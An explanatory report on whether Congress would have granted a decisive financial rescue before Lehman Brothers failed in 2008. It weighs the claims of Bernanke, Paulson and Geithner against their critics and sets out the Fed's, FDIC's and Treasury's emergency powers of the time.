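# Whether a decisive financial rescue was politically possible before the crash of September 2008

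## What went wrong in 2008, and what would have counted as a decisive rescue?

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and grew into a panic that froze credit markets in the United States and much of Europe. The US economy lost 8.8 million jobs, half of them in the six months after the panic peaked in the autumn of 2008, according to the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. The panic eased only after Congress gave the Treasury a $700 billion rescue fund and the Treasury began putting some of that money into banks, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

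Three officials led the response: Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or "the Fed"); Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary; and Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. All three have since said that Congress would not have granted such powers before a large and visible failure. If they are right, a better plan in the spring of 2008 would have made little difference. But if they could have persuaded Congress earlier, they might have prevented the disaster by acting sooner.

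### How a fall in house prices breaks a bank

US house prices rose at double-digit annual rates for 27 consecutive months and peaked in mid-2006. The FDIC's *Origins of the Crisis* describes how lenders relaxed their standards during the boom, and financial firms bundled the resulting mortgages into securities and sold them to investors around the world. Once prices fell, many borrowers could neither keep up their payments nor refinance. Defaults rose and the securities lost value. The securities were so complicated that outsiders could not easily tell which firms would bear the losses.

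Whether a bank survives a loss of that kind depends on its capital, which is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) gives the example of a bank with $100 of assets and $90 of debts, which has $10 of capital. Capital is money that the owners have put in or left in, and the bank has already spent it on loans and securities. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, warn against speaking of banks "holding" capital, as if it were cash in a vault. Unlike debt, capital does not have to be repaid, so losses fall on it first.

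Suppose that the bank's $100 consists of $5 in cash and $95 in sound mortgages. A rumour spreads, and some of the bank's creditors ask for $20 back this week. The bank has to raise $15 quickly by selling mortgages, and if buyers will pay only 75 cents on the dollar, it must sell $20 worth. The $5 loss reduces its capital from $10 to $5. The bank's only problem before the sale was a shortage of cash, which economists call a liquidity problem. A central bank can solve it by lending the bank $15 and taking mortgages as collateral (property that the lender keeps if the borrower does not repay). The bank can then pay its creditors without selling anything.

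Now suppose instead that the mortgages really have lost $12 of their value. The bank owns $88 and owes $90. It is insolvent, and a loan does not help:

| | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| Mortgages lose $12 | $88 | $90 | −$2 |
| The central bank then lends $20 | $108 | $110 | −$2 |
| Or: the government instead buys $10 of new shares | $98 | $90 | $8 |

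A loan of any size adds equally to a bank's assets and its debts. Money the bank receives for shares adds to its assets but not its debts, because the bank does not owe it to anyone.

In a crisis, illiquidity and insolvency feed each other. A creditor who suspects insolvency has good reason to withdraw early, since the first to ask get paid in full and the last may not. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* describes how depositors may even flee a bank because of what they hear about similar or neighbouring institutions. The withdrawals force hurried sales, the sales push down prices, and lower prices reduce the capital of every other firm with the same assets. A bank that was only short of cash can be insolvent by the end of the week, and nobody, including its regulators, can say exactly when it became insolvent.

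The systemically important banks entered the crisis with little capital. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail* puts it at about 4% of their assets in 2007, so a 4% fall in the value of those assets was enough to wipe it out.

### Investment banks

An investment bank in 2008 helped companies and governments sell shares and bonds, traded securities for clients, and held a large stock of securities on its own account. Unlike a commercial bank, it took no ordinary deposits. It paid for its securities by borrowing for very short periods, often overnight. One common method was the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which the bank handed over securities for cash and promised to buy them back, usually the next day, for slightly more. It also issued commercial paper, a short-term IOU. Much of the cash came from money market funds, which pool savings, hold short-term debt and aim to pay savers back exactly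 $1 for each $1 share.

The arrangement worked as long as lenders renewed every morning. If they stopped, the investment bank had to find the money that day.

It also had less capital to absorb losses, relative to its assets, than a commercial bank. The Joint Economic Committee's *Financial Meltdown and Policy Response* (2008), which the committee's Republican staff wrote during the panic, puts leverage (assets divided by capital) at the end of March 2008 at 30.7 for Lehman Brothers, against an average of 8.8 for US commercial banks and savings institutions. At Lehman's ratio, a fall of a little over 3% in the value of its assets would have used up its capital. Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, had even less capital for its size. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, or FCIC (2010), which Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, heard that by one measure Bear's assets had been 38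 times its tangible equity.

After the 1930s, ordinary depositors mostly stopped running on commercial banks, because the FDIC promises to repay them, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In exchange, banks accept supervision and capital rules. The promise covers only deposits at insured banks, so it did not protect a money market fund that had lent to Lehman overnight. Geithner (2019) estimates in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* that the institutions inside this system made up slightly less than half of American finance by 2007. Investment banks, money market funds and the big insurer AIG were outside it, as were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies with government charters that bought and guaranteed a large share of American mortgages.

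### From August 2007 to October 2008

The conventional starting date for the crisis is August 2007, as the St. Louis Fed's *Some Perspectives on the Notorious Summer of 2008* (2014) points out, though many people remember it as starting with Lehman. Congress therefore had thirteen months in which it might have acted. Most of the dates below come from the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*, and the sums that the Fed lent over Bear Stearns come from Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions*.

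| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August 2007 | BNP Paribas, a French bank, freezes three funds because it cannot value their US mortgage assets. |
| 14 March 2008 | The New York Fed lends Bear Stearns $12.9 billion, through JPMorgan Chase, under an emergency clause of the Federal Reserve Act. |
| 16 March 2008 | JPMorgan agrees to buy Bear Stearns; the New York Fed will lend about $29 billion against assets that JPMorgan does not want. |
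| July 2008 | Paulson asks Congress for power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Congress passes the Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA). |
| 7 September 2008 | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. |
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. |
| 16 September 2008 | The Fed lends AIG $85 billion; a money market fund with losses on Lehman's debt cannot pay $1 a share, and a run on such funds begins. |
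| 18 September 2008 | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for a $700 billion rescue fund. |
| 19 September 2008 | The Treasury announces a guarantee for money market funds. |
| 29 September 2008 | The House of Representatives rejects the rescue bill, 228 to 205. |
| 3 October 2008 | The House passes a revised bill, 263 to 171, which creates the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). |
| 14 October 2008 | The Treasury announces $250 billion of capital for banks, and nine large banks agree to take it; the FDIC guarantees new bank debt. |

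In the four days after Lehman's bankruptcy, it became hard to see the crisis as only Wall Street's problem. Savers pulled out of money market funds, and the funds stopped buying commercial paper. Swagel, who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, reports in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that large industrial companies that relied on commercial paper warned the Treasury they would soon run short of cash.

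### What a decisive rescue would have contained

In this report, a "decisive rescue" means a package large enough to stop a run on the whole financial system. It combines public capital, guarantees and a legal way to close failing firms, none of which can replace the others.

New capital directly makes up the shortfall on a bank's balance sheet. The Treasury's first idea in September 2008, buying mortgage securities from banks, was a weaker remedy. If the government pays the insolvent bank in the example $10 for mortgages worth $10, the bank exchanges one asset for another and its capital is still minus $2. The purchase raises the bank's capital only if the government overpays. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, add that a dollar spent on assets buys a dollar of assets, whereas a dollar of new capital can support between $8 and $12 of lending. All three helped design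 the Treasury's capital programme and are hardly neutral about it, but the arithmetic does not depend on their opinion of the programme.

Government guarantees stop creditors from running while a bank is being recapitalized, because creditors who will be paid either way gain nothing by leaving first. A guarantee alone would leave the public liable for the debts of banks that are still insolvent, and new capital alone might go straight to creditors who were already withdrawing their money. The October measures combined the two, and the FDIC eventually guaranteed more than $600 billion of debt.

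The third part is resolution authority, the power to take over a failing financial firm and sell it or wind it down outside ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC had this power over insured banks, but no agency had it over investment banks or insurers. Lehman and AIG could therefore only be bought, rescued or sent to bankruptcy court. Congress did not fill this gap until 2010, so even the measures of October 2008 did not strictly meet the definition. The gap mattered less by then, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the last two big independent investment banks, had become bank holding companies, whose debts the FDIC could guarantee.

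A decisive rescue also had to be large enough, which rules out most of what was done before September. In the second half of 2007 financial institutions raised more than $83 billion from private investors, by Jester and colleagues' count, but this did not reassure the market. The Fed lent to banks from the first weeks of the crisis and to investment banks from March 2008. These loans gave the institutions more time, in some cases perhaps a good deal more, but could not replace lost capital across the system. Even the October programme had to be supplemented in November, when Citigroup received another $20 billion.

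The officials' claim also depends on what Congress could see. A "visible catastrophe" here means a large failure that has already happened and that a legislator or voter can recognise without trusting an expert's forecast. Lehman's bankruptcy and the run on money market funds clearly qualify, but a Treasury memo about what might happen to banks next year does not. Bear Stearns is a borderline case. Everyone could see that a firm with some $400 billion of assets had nearly collapsed in a week, but the Fed's loan and the sale to JPMorgan prevented most of the damage, which left officials with weak evidence to show a sceptical congressman. "Before the crash" therefore means before 15 September 2008.

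### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about 2008 often do not distinguish between whether officials saw the danger, whether they had the power to deal with it, and whether Congress would have given them more power if they had asked.

The record on foresight is mixed. Paulson told his staff to prepare for a financial shock when he arrived at the Treasury in the summer of 2006, and by March 2008 they had written down the options that later became TARP. Yet Geithner concedes that in early 2008 he and his colleagues did not know how bad things might get or which firms were most exposed. The FCIC rejected the suggestion that no one could have foreseen or prevented the crisis. These accounts can both be true, because officials could see that a crisis was possible without knowing how large it would be or when it would come.

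Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019) argue in *Firefighting* that the tools they started with were too weak to stop the panic. Geithner says that in 2007 no part of the US government had the power to put capital into any financial firm. Critics accept much of this but dispute the limits of the Fed's power to lend, especially to Lehman.

This report is about the third question, but the other two can mislead us about the answer. An official who does not expect a catastrophe will not ask Congress for $700 billion to prevent one, so his failure to ask does not show how Congress would have responded. If the Fed could lawfully have done more on its own, the mood in Congress mattered less than the officials suggest. The officials also have a reason to say that Congress would never have acted, because that excuses them for not asking. Swagel, who argues that legislation was possible only once Paulson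 and Bernanke could say that the crisis was "at the doorstep", admits that an insider's account like his will look defensive.

He also grants that by then it might well be too late to head off the crisis. The administration did not ask Congress for a general bank rescue until 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman failed, so there is no earlier vote to show whether Congress would have passed one.

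## Why did Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson think Congress would not act before a crash?

In their books and interviews, Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson say they did not ask Congress for a general bank rescue before Lehman failed because it would have refused, and a refusal might have brought on the crash they feared.

1. A decisive rescue required powers that only a new law could give.
2. Congress would not pass anything as unpopular as a bank rescue until members and their voters could see serious damage.
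3. A request that Congress turned down could itself start a panic.
4. The officials therefore had to manage with the powers they had, and ask for more only when the crisis was plain to everyone.

Few people dispute that putting public capital into banks needed a new law. In an interview on the website of WUSF (2010), a Florida public radio station, Paulson recalled facing the Lehman weekend with "an incomplete toolbox". Geithner told Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission investigators (*Closed Session*, 2009) that the only emergency powers a president had in a financial panic were to declare a national bank holiday and to close the markets. Swagel says academics who write that the government should have "forced" banks to do something should name the section of the US code that allows it.

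The forecast about Congress rested on how many votes each party would supply, as well as on ideology. Democrats had controlled both chambers since the start of 2007, and Swagel describes their leaders' relations with the Bush White House as distrustful. He thinks House Republicans would have opposed letting the government buy a large part of the banking system, and that Democrats would not have voted for such an unpopular bill without enough Republican votes to give them political cover. Even in September 2008, after Lehman went bankrupt, he writes, Congress would never have approved an open proposal to put capital into banks.

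Bernanke and Paulson tell similar stories in a joint interview with Geithner that the American radio programme Marketplace recorded in March 2018. While they were arguing for TARP, a Republican congressman told them that his community was not seeing any problems yet. A congresswoman said they had convinced her, but her constituents believed in free markets, so she could only pray for them. Members who spoke like this after Lehman's bankruptcy would presumably have been harder to persuade in the spring of 2008.

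### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Bernanke makes the strongest version of this claim. He writes in his memoir, *The Courage to Act*, that Congress "would never have acted" without the failure of some large firm and the damage that followed. Kiplinger's admiring column *Bernanke's Ultimate Legacy* quotes the passage, in which Bernanke argues that if the Fed had somehow saved Lehman, it would have lacked the capacity and political support for any later rescue. On this view, some large firm had to fail before Congress would pass the legislation, which also makes the loss of Lehman look less like a mistake.

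Geithner's memoir, *Stress Test*, describes two different obstacles to acting earlier, in passages that Gorton (2015) quotes in *Stress for Success*. In one, Geithner says things "had to get a lot worse" before Congress would even consider giving the officials more authority. In the other, he says that only Lehman's failure and the danger that AIG would follow convinced Bush and Paulson to ask for that authority. If the president and the Treasury secretary still needed persuading in mid-September, the administration's own reluctance had kept the question from reaching Congress.

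Paulson told Marketplace he did not think any of the three believed they could have got the powers sooner. When the interviewer asked whether it took Lehman's collapse to get TARP, he called that an oversimplification, but then said the shock had "energized the system politically". In their joint book, *Firefighting*, the three regret more generally that they had to lobby politicians for stronger powers when the crisis was already under way. They also write that once a crisis is clearly systemic, acting too late causes more trouble than acting too early, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for Congress.

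Swagel's claim is weaker than Bernanke's because it leaves a narrow opening for prevention, which Bernanke rules out. Swagel says that Treasury staff saw "little prospect" of congressional approval in March 2008, but his condition for a law was a crisis "at the doorstep", which could be met before the crisis happened.

The House at first voted down TARP on 29 September, even though Lehman had already failed. Michael Grunwald, a journalist who helped Geithner with *Stress Test*, argues that such a Congress "certainly wouldn't have granted it" before a failure of similar size (quoted in Pathe 2014, *Six years after Lehman, debating Fed independence and bank insolvency*). This is the neatest argument for the officials' claim, but Grunwald has to assume that a request in the spring would have met the same objections, with less evidence behind it. In September the Treasury wanted $700 billion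 quickly, and Paulson says the worst of the crisis arrived just before a national election. Supporters of a smaller bill in April would have had less visible damage to point to, but members would have had more time to read it and longer before they faced the voters.

### The danger of asking and being refused

Congress's reluctance alone does not explain why the officials kept quiet. If a refusal would have done no harm, they could have asked in the spring and again in the autumn.

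Paulson says the warning needed to persuade Congress would itself have brought down Lehman. After Bear Stearns, he and Bernanke told Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, that the government needed emergency powers over failing investment banks. Paulson told Marketplace that Frank replied Congress would not grant them unless the two men came and screamed that Lehman was about to fail with disastrous results, and perhaps not even then. Paulson says Lehman would have failed the day after such a warning. It borrowed overnight, and its lenders would not have renewed their loans the next morning after hearing the Treasury secretary predict its collapse. If Congress had then refused to act, lenders to every similar firm would also have known that no help was coming.

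Invented numbers can illustrate when waiting is the better choice. Let *c* be the chance of a crash if the officials say nothing, *r* the chance of a crash if they ask Congress for new powers and it refuses, and *p* the chance that it agrees. Count a crash as a loss of 100, and suppose that the new powers would prevent one. The average loss is 100 × *c* from waiting and 100 × (1 − *p*) × *r* from asking. Asking is better whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*r*.

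| Situation | *c* | *r* | *p* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash uncertain, Congress hostile | 40% | 80% | 10% | 40 | 72 |
| Crash uncertain, Congress friendly | 40% | 80% | 70% | 40 | 24 |
| A refusal does no harm, Congress hostile | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40 | 36 |
| Crash almost certain, Congress hostile | 90% | 100% | 20% | 90 | 80 |

If the chance of a crash is 40% and a refusal by Congress would double it, the officials should ask for a rescue only if they think Congress is more likely than not to agree. If a refusal would not change the chance of a crash, asking is worthwhile whenever Congress might agree. The argument for not asking therefore depends at least as much on how much harm a refusal would do as on how likely Congress is to agree.

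Whether to ask Congress also depended on how likely the officials thought a crash was. Swagel writes in a 2015 paper on the crisis, excerpted in beSpacific's *Legal, Political and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response*, that in late 2007 and early 2008 policymakers believed Fed lending and a modest fiscal stimulus would be enough. By the rescue of Bear Stearns in March they no longer thought so, but Paulson admits that he underestimated the problem at every step. When a crash is nearly certain, a refusal can do little further harm, and even a 20% chance of success justifies asking. So the officials would have had good reason to hold back in the spring and go to Congress on 18 September even if Congress had been equally hostile on both dates. The timing of their request is therefore weak evidence about whether Lehman's collapse changed members' minds.

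The example overstates the case for asking Congress in one respect, because new powers might not prevent a crash even if Congress granted them. Gorton warns that overwhelming force, if used too early, can signal that matters are worse than the market thinks. Paulson saw a similar effect when the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and investors concluded that if those two held so many bad mortgages, Lehman might be in terrible shape. On the other hand, officials can make a refusal less dangerous by sounding out leaders in private, as in the conversation with Frank, which did not start a run, or by presenting an emergency power as ordinary regulatory reform.

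### What the critics say

The officials' claim was never tested for public capital or a general guarantee, but they did seek another power they lacked, to wind down large, complex firms. Geithner told the commission that Paulson proposed legislation for this in the immediate aftermath of Bear Stearns. Paulson and Bernanke both supported such a power in public on 10 July 2008, at the hearing printed as the House Financial Services Committee's *Systemic Risk and the Financial Markets* (2008), but they did not press for it urgently. ABC7 New York reported that Frank thought it more important to "do it right" than to act quickly, that Paulson and Bernanke agreed, and that Paulson called it realistically difficult to get things done that year. Congress's failure to act on this request is therefore weak evidence of how it would have treated an urgent one.

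In June 2008, three months before Lehman failed, Paulson asked a meeting of economic officials what emergency powers they might want. According to two participants, in an account that HuffPost carried, Geithner proposed asking Congress to let the president guarantee all the debt in the banking system. Salon (2009) reported that the proposal "quickly died amid protests" and that Geithner now seemed to be denying it. If the participants remembered correctly, officials dropped the proposal before it reached Congress.

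Paulson's defence is that officials can judge Congress without forcing a vote. He had some experience of this, having tried and failed in the autumn of 2006 to get a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frank, who chaired the committee that would have handled the bill, had also advised him directly. But that advice concerned powers over failing investment banks, and the account of it comes from Paulson, who says that Frank remembers it the same way.

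The witnesses have an interest in the claim, and they are also not independent of one another. Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson wrote a book together, Swagel worked for Paulson, and Grunwald helped Geithner. Their agreement should count for little more than one careful account. Ryan Cooper, in The Week's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout*, calls their argument for stronger crisis powers deceptive, a bid to let financial elites escape the consequences of their misdeeds. Charles Dumas of Lombard Street Research, quoted in Euromoney's *Paulson demanded unprecedented power, but his track record did not warrant it*, offers a simpler explanation, that Paulson and Bernanke had six months to prepare before Bear Stearns and six more before the next round, and were not ready either time.

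Swagel has a partial reply. He admits how his account will look, and he also describes chronic disorganization in the Treasury and a haphazard policy process across the administration. People who are only protecting themselves do not usually volunteer that, so his honesty is more credible. But his description also gives Dumas some support, because disorganization, rather than anything to do with Congress, might explain why the Treasury did not ask.

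A more damaging criticism is that the officials helped create the reluctance they complain about. At the July hearing, Paulson said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "working through this challenging period" and that their regulator considered them adequately capitalized. He declined to speculate about whether such firms threatened the financial system. Lehman's shares plunged the same day. A member of Congress who believed Paulson had no reason to vote for a bank rescue. Paulson agreed with the Marketplace interviewer that a better-informed public would have made the officials' work easier. He said that when he had to choose between steadying the markets and telling the public what it wanted to hear, he chose to steady the markets.

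He may well have been right to avoid a frank warning, since it could have started the run. But he was then partly responsible for the low chance of success he gave a request to Congress, and for the distrust he met later. Brookings' *Why America's responses to the financial crisis brought us to the edge* argues that crisis managers who dismiss complaints about fairness suffer for it even in the short run, when politicians turn public anger into hasty restrictions. Cooper thinks the public might have accepted a forceful rescue if the government had paired it with strong help for the middle and working classes. Swagel doubts this because Congress was reluctant to support a programme that openly rewarded borrowers it regarded as irresponsible, though neither man can cite a vote on such a package.

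Two other critics think the argument about Congress is irrelevant. Peter Wallison, a member of the FCIC, argues in *In his new memoir, Ben Bernanke is wrong about the fall of Lehman* (2015) that the rescue of Bear Stearns taught investors to expect help for any large firm, so they panicked when Lehman got none. He believes the Fed could have lent to Lehman but that Paulson would not support it, and he cites a conference call four days before the bankruptcy in which Paulson said he did not want to be known as "Mr. Bailout". In CEPR's *If the Fed had Bailed Out Lehman, Who Would Have Stopped Them?* (2014), the economist Dean Baker says nobody would have had legal standing to block a rescue, and that the officials invented the legal obstacle afterwards. He also denies that letting the big banks fail would have caused a second Great Depression.

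If either man is right about the Fed's powers, the officials could have done more without Congress than they admit, but they still could not have carried out a decisive rescue. Grunwald's best point against both men is that even after a loan to Lehman, lawful or not, the government would still have been unable to put large amounts of capital into the rest of the system. Wallison can answer only by denying that the system needed the capital, and he does say it is unclear whether any of the largest banks did. Citigroup's troubles that autumn make this hard to accept.

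### What would count for and against the claim

One clear case of Congress granting a comparable power on a warning alone would refute Bernanke's "never", but not necessarily Swagel's "little prospect". No document can show how Congress would have voted, so the evidence has to be indirect.

| Question | Evidence for the officials' claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials sound out Congress in 2007 and 2008? | Notes from the time record refusals by several leaders | Officials asked hardly anyone, or met some willingness |
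| Why did Congress pass HERA in July 2008? | Members acted because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were already visibly failing | Members granted large powers mainly on a forecast |
| Why did House members change their votes between 29 September and 3 October? | Falling markets and alarm at home moved them | Concessions moved them, and an earlier bill could have offered the same |
| Did legislatures elsewhere act sooner? | They too waited for a large failure | Some granted similar powers while the danger was still a prediction |
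| Could the Fed and Treasury have managed with existing powers? | Even on a generous reading of the law, the banks would have stayed short of capital | Existing powers were enough, so Congress mattered less |

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule compare 2008 with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and find that in both cases Congress delegated large new powers to the executive. That fits the officials' claim, but studying only disasters that happened leaves out cases in which a legislature acted early and the disaster never came.

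Even after the crash, Congress did not grant everything the officials wanted. In March 2009 Geithner and Bernanke asked for power to take over large failing firms, and John Boehner, the leader of the House Republicans, called the proposal "an unprecedented grab of power", according to The Washington Times (2009). Congress had approved $700 billion in about two weeks while markets were collapsing, but it did not pass this power, known as resolution authority, until 2010, even though its members had already seen severe damage by March 2009.

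## What emergency powers did the government have before September 2008, and which did it lack?

In early 2008 the US government had strong powers over failing banks and weak ones over every other kind of financial firm. Congress had written most of its emergency laws after waves of bank failures, in the 1930s and again around 1990, and much lending had since moved to firms those laws barely covered. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt list the tools officials had in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018). They were the chief lawyers of the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, so they are defending their own advice, but few people dispute most of the list. They start from the rule that a government agency, unlike a private company, needs legal authority for whatever it does.

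| Tool | Who held it | Whom it could help | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary central bank loans (section 10B) | Fed | Banks and other deposit-takers with collateral | Lend to investment banks or insurers; supply capital |
| Emergency loans (section 13(3)) | Fed | Any person or company, in "unusual and exigent" circumstances | Supply capital; lend without an endorsement or collateral |
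| Deposit insurance and receivership | FDIC | Insured banks and their depositors | Take over an investment bank or insurer |
| Systemic risk exception | FDIC, with the Treasury, the Fed and the president | Other creditors of insured banks | Reach firms outside deposit insurance |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury | Markets whose trouble threatened the dollar | Spend beyond about $50 billion, or for unrelated purposes |
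| Trading halts | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stock exchanges | Lend to a failing securities firm |
| Bank holiday | President | No single firm, since it closed every bank | Keep a bank open; reach other kinds of firm |

No agency could buy shares in a bank, or buy its bad mortgages.

### Loans from the Federal Reserve

Section 10B of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed's regional Reserve Banks lend to deposit-taking institutions against collateral, in normal times as well as in crises. The Fed turned to this power first, offering banks loans for up to 30 days instead of overnight in August 2007, but a bank that borrowed from the Fed risked looking as if nobody else would lend to it. In December the Fed began auctioning loans to avoid this stigma. Other parts of the Act limited how much a bank could pass on to its affiliates, so Citibank, for example, could not borrow from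 the Fed and hand most of the money to its securities business.

For everyone else there was section 13(3). As it stood in 2008, the Fed could lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" on three main conditions:

1. At least five of the seven members of the Federal Reserve Board had to find that circumstances were unusual and exigent, and approve the loan.
2. The Reserve Bank making the loan needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.
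3. Somebody had to guarantee the loan, or the borrower had to provide collateral, "to the satisfaction" of that Reserve Bank.

Before 2008 the Fed had lent under this clause only during the Great Depression. It lent about $1.5 million in all, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. In 1991 Congress made it easier to lend to securities firms, but the Fed did not use the wider power for another 16 years.

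The clause does not specify how much collateral is enough. Alvarez and colleagues argue that a loan made without expecting full repayment is partly a gift, and that Congress gave the Fed power to make loans but not gifts. They also mention an earlier version of the clause, which would have given the power to a different agency and required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured. Congress left those words out of section 13(3), which suggests it wanted the Fed to have some latitude. Critics of the Lehman decision think the Fed had more latitude than it admitted. But even on a generous reading, the clause authorizes only loans, and lending to a bank that owes more than it owns does not make it solvent.

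### How the FDIC closes a bank

The FDIC's powers went much further, though only over insured banks. It usually closes a bank over a weekend:

1. Regulators, rather than the bank's managers or creditors, decide when the bank has failed. The FDIC becomes its receiver, which means that it takes control of the bank and settles its debts.
2. The FDIC finds a healthy bank to take over the deposits. Its staff arrive after the failed bank has shut its doors for the day, usually on a Friday.
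3. Overnight the insured deposits move to the new bank, and customers can still use cash machines.
4. On Monday the branches reopen under the new owner's name.
5. The FDIC sells whatever the buyer did not want and pays the remaining creditors in an order fixed by law. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

Sometimes a bank runs out of cash before the FDIC can find a buyer. The FDIC then sets up a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that takes over the business until it can be sold.

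Large creditors can still lose money when a bank fails, which gives them a reason to watch what the bank does. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the method for handling the failure that costs its insurance fund least. The systemic risk exception lifts that requirement if the FDIC, the Fed, the Treasury and the president agree that the cheapest method would endanger the financial system. The FDIC can then protect creditors who would otherwise lose money.

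### Why nobody could do this for Bear Stearns, Lehman or AIG

Investment banks and insurers like AIG fell under ordinary bankruptcy law, in which private parties decide when to start proceedings and a court divides up what is left. In a July 2008 speech, Paulson contrasted this with the system for insured banks, in which regulators decide when to start and largely take the court's place. He said bankruptcy makes creditors more careful but could badly disrupt markets in a crisis.

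Bernanke (2008), in *Financial Regulation and Financial Stability*, described the disruption that would have followed if Bear Stearns had gone bankrupt in March 2008. Firms on the other side of thousands of its derivatives contracts (bets on, or insurance against, changes in prices) would have struggled to work out how much they stood to lose while rushing to replace those contracts. Money market funds that had lent to Bear overnight would have been left with its securities instead of cash, and would have had to sell them into a falling market.

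An investment bank also lacked what lets the FDIC close a failed bank over a weekend. It had no insurance fund, its lenders could withdraw their money in a day, and its supervisor had little authority. The SEC oversaw the parent companies of the big investment banks under a voluntary agreement with them. After March 2008 the Fed put two employees inside Lehman, but Bernanke (2010), in *Lessons from the Failure of Lehman Brothers*, says they could only gather information. When the Fed and the SEC tested Lehman's cash reserves that spring and summer, they found serious deficiencies and strongly urged the managers to correct them, but neither agency had the power to take over the firm if the managers didn't.

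A large non-bank in trouble therefore needed a private buyer or a loan against collateral to avoid bankruptcy. Bear Stearns got both. AIG got a loan because it could pledge profitable insurance subsidiaries. Barclays, a British bank, was interested in buying Lehman but could not guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote. The Fed judged that Lehman did not have enough good collateral for the loan it needed, so Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

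### The Bear Stearns loan

Bear Stearns had borrowed mostly against collateral, and neither the investment banks nor their regulators had expected lenders to stop lending to a firm that could offer it. But by mid-March, markets were so bad that lenders doubted they could sell the collateral for what they were owed, and they asked for their money back.

On the morning of Friday 14 March, the Federal Reserve Board met to keep Bear Stearns from failing before the weekend. It planned to lend to JPMorgan's bank, which would pass the money on to Bear. The Fed could normally lend to a bank under section 10B alone. But all the collateral belonged to Bear, and JPMorgan would owe the Fed nothing if Bear failed to repay. The Board therefore concluded that it was really lending to Bear and had to use section 13(3), which required five votes.

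The Board had only four governors available, because two of the seven seats were vacant and another governor was travelling and out of reach. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress had amended the law to let the available governors act by unanimous vote if they found the matter could not wait. The Board voted 4–0, and for the first time since 1934 the Fed lent to a firm that took no deposits.

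Over the weekend JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear. The Fed promised to lend about $28.8 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane LLC, which would take over the mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want. JPMorgan lent Maiden Lane another $1 billion and agreed to take the first losses, up to that amount. The Fed eventually got its money back in full, with interest. But the rescue also depended on a guarantee that no government agency could have given. JPMorgan guaranteed Bear's obligations while the sale went through, which gave Bear's creditors a reason to stay.

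Congress did not try to stop the Fed. Bernanke later told a House committee that he had kept congressional leaders informed over the weekend and had sensed no objection. He added that he thought the Fed should respond to such emergencies unless Congress told him otherwise. Congressional leaders were therefore willing to let the Fed stretch an old power when a large firm was about to fail. This was much easier for them than creating a new power, which would have required a vote.

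### The guarantee for money market funds

The Treasury had even less freedom than the Fed. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids it to spend, lend, guarantee debts or buy assets without Congress's approval. The only money it could use in a panic was the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had set up under the Gold Reserve Act to steady the value of the dollar.

In the week after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to stop the run on money market funds. It argued that this served the purpose for which Congress had created the Fund, because frightened savers were forcing money market funds to dump their assets, the damage would spread abroad, and the dollar would fall. The run subsided after the Treasury announced its programme on 19 September. Each money market fund that took part paid a premium, and if it could not meet withdrawals, the Treasury would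 buy its assets at book value plus any interest due, whatever the market price.

In October, Congress allowed the guarantee to continue but barred the Treasury from using the fund this way again.

Officials' actions after Lehman failed suggest that they had some power to act without a new law. Within four days, they had used a statute about exchange rates to offer a large guarantee. In October the FDIC guaranteed new bank debt under a broad reading of its systemic risk exception. Officials could have used both powers in the spring if they had been willing to read them as boldly then. Nobody has found a comparable reading that would have let the Treasury buy bank shares or take over an investment bank, so officials did need Congress for those two parts of a decisive rescue.

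### What officials asked for in the summer of 2008

Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, was the first in 2008 to call publicly for the power to take over investment banks, according to The Washington Times (2008). In a June speech quoted by HousingWire, she argued for a "process or protocol" for an important investment bank close to failure. In Wrightson's *Sheila Bair*, a collection of her remarks, she asks more specifically for a "special receivership process" outside bankruptcy, like the one for commercial banks.

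Paulson soon joined her. In a speech quoted in Wrightson's *Henry Paulson*, he said only that the government should "clarify" how it would wind down firms that were not banks. He was more specific on 2 July at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, where he said regulators needed additional emergency authority so that a large firm could fail without bringing down the system. He said that shareholders and creditors should bear the costs, that the trigger for using the authority should be very high, "such as a bankruptcy filing", and that any use of public money should be extraordinary.

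Six days later Bernanke said the Fed had helped to sell Bear Stearns only because no government body had any other tool. He suggested the FDIC's procedures as a possible model, but said only that Congress "may wish to consider whether new tools are needed" and that the details required more study.

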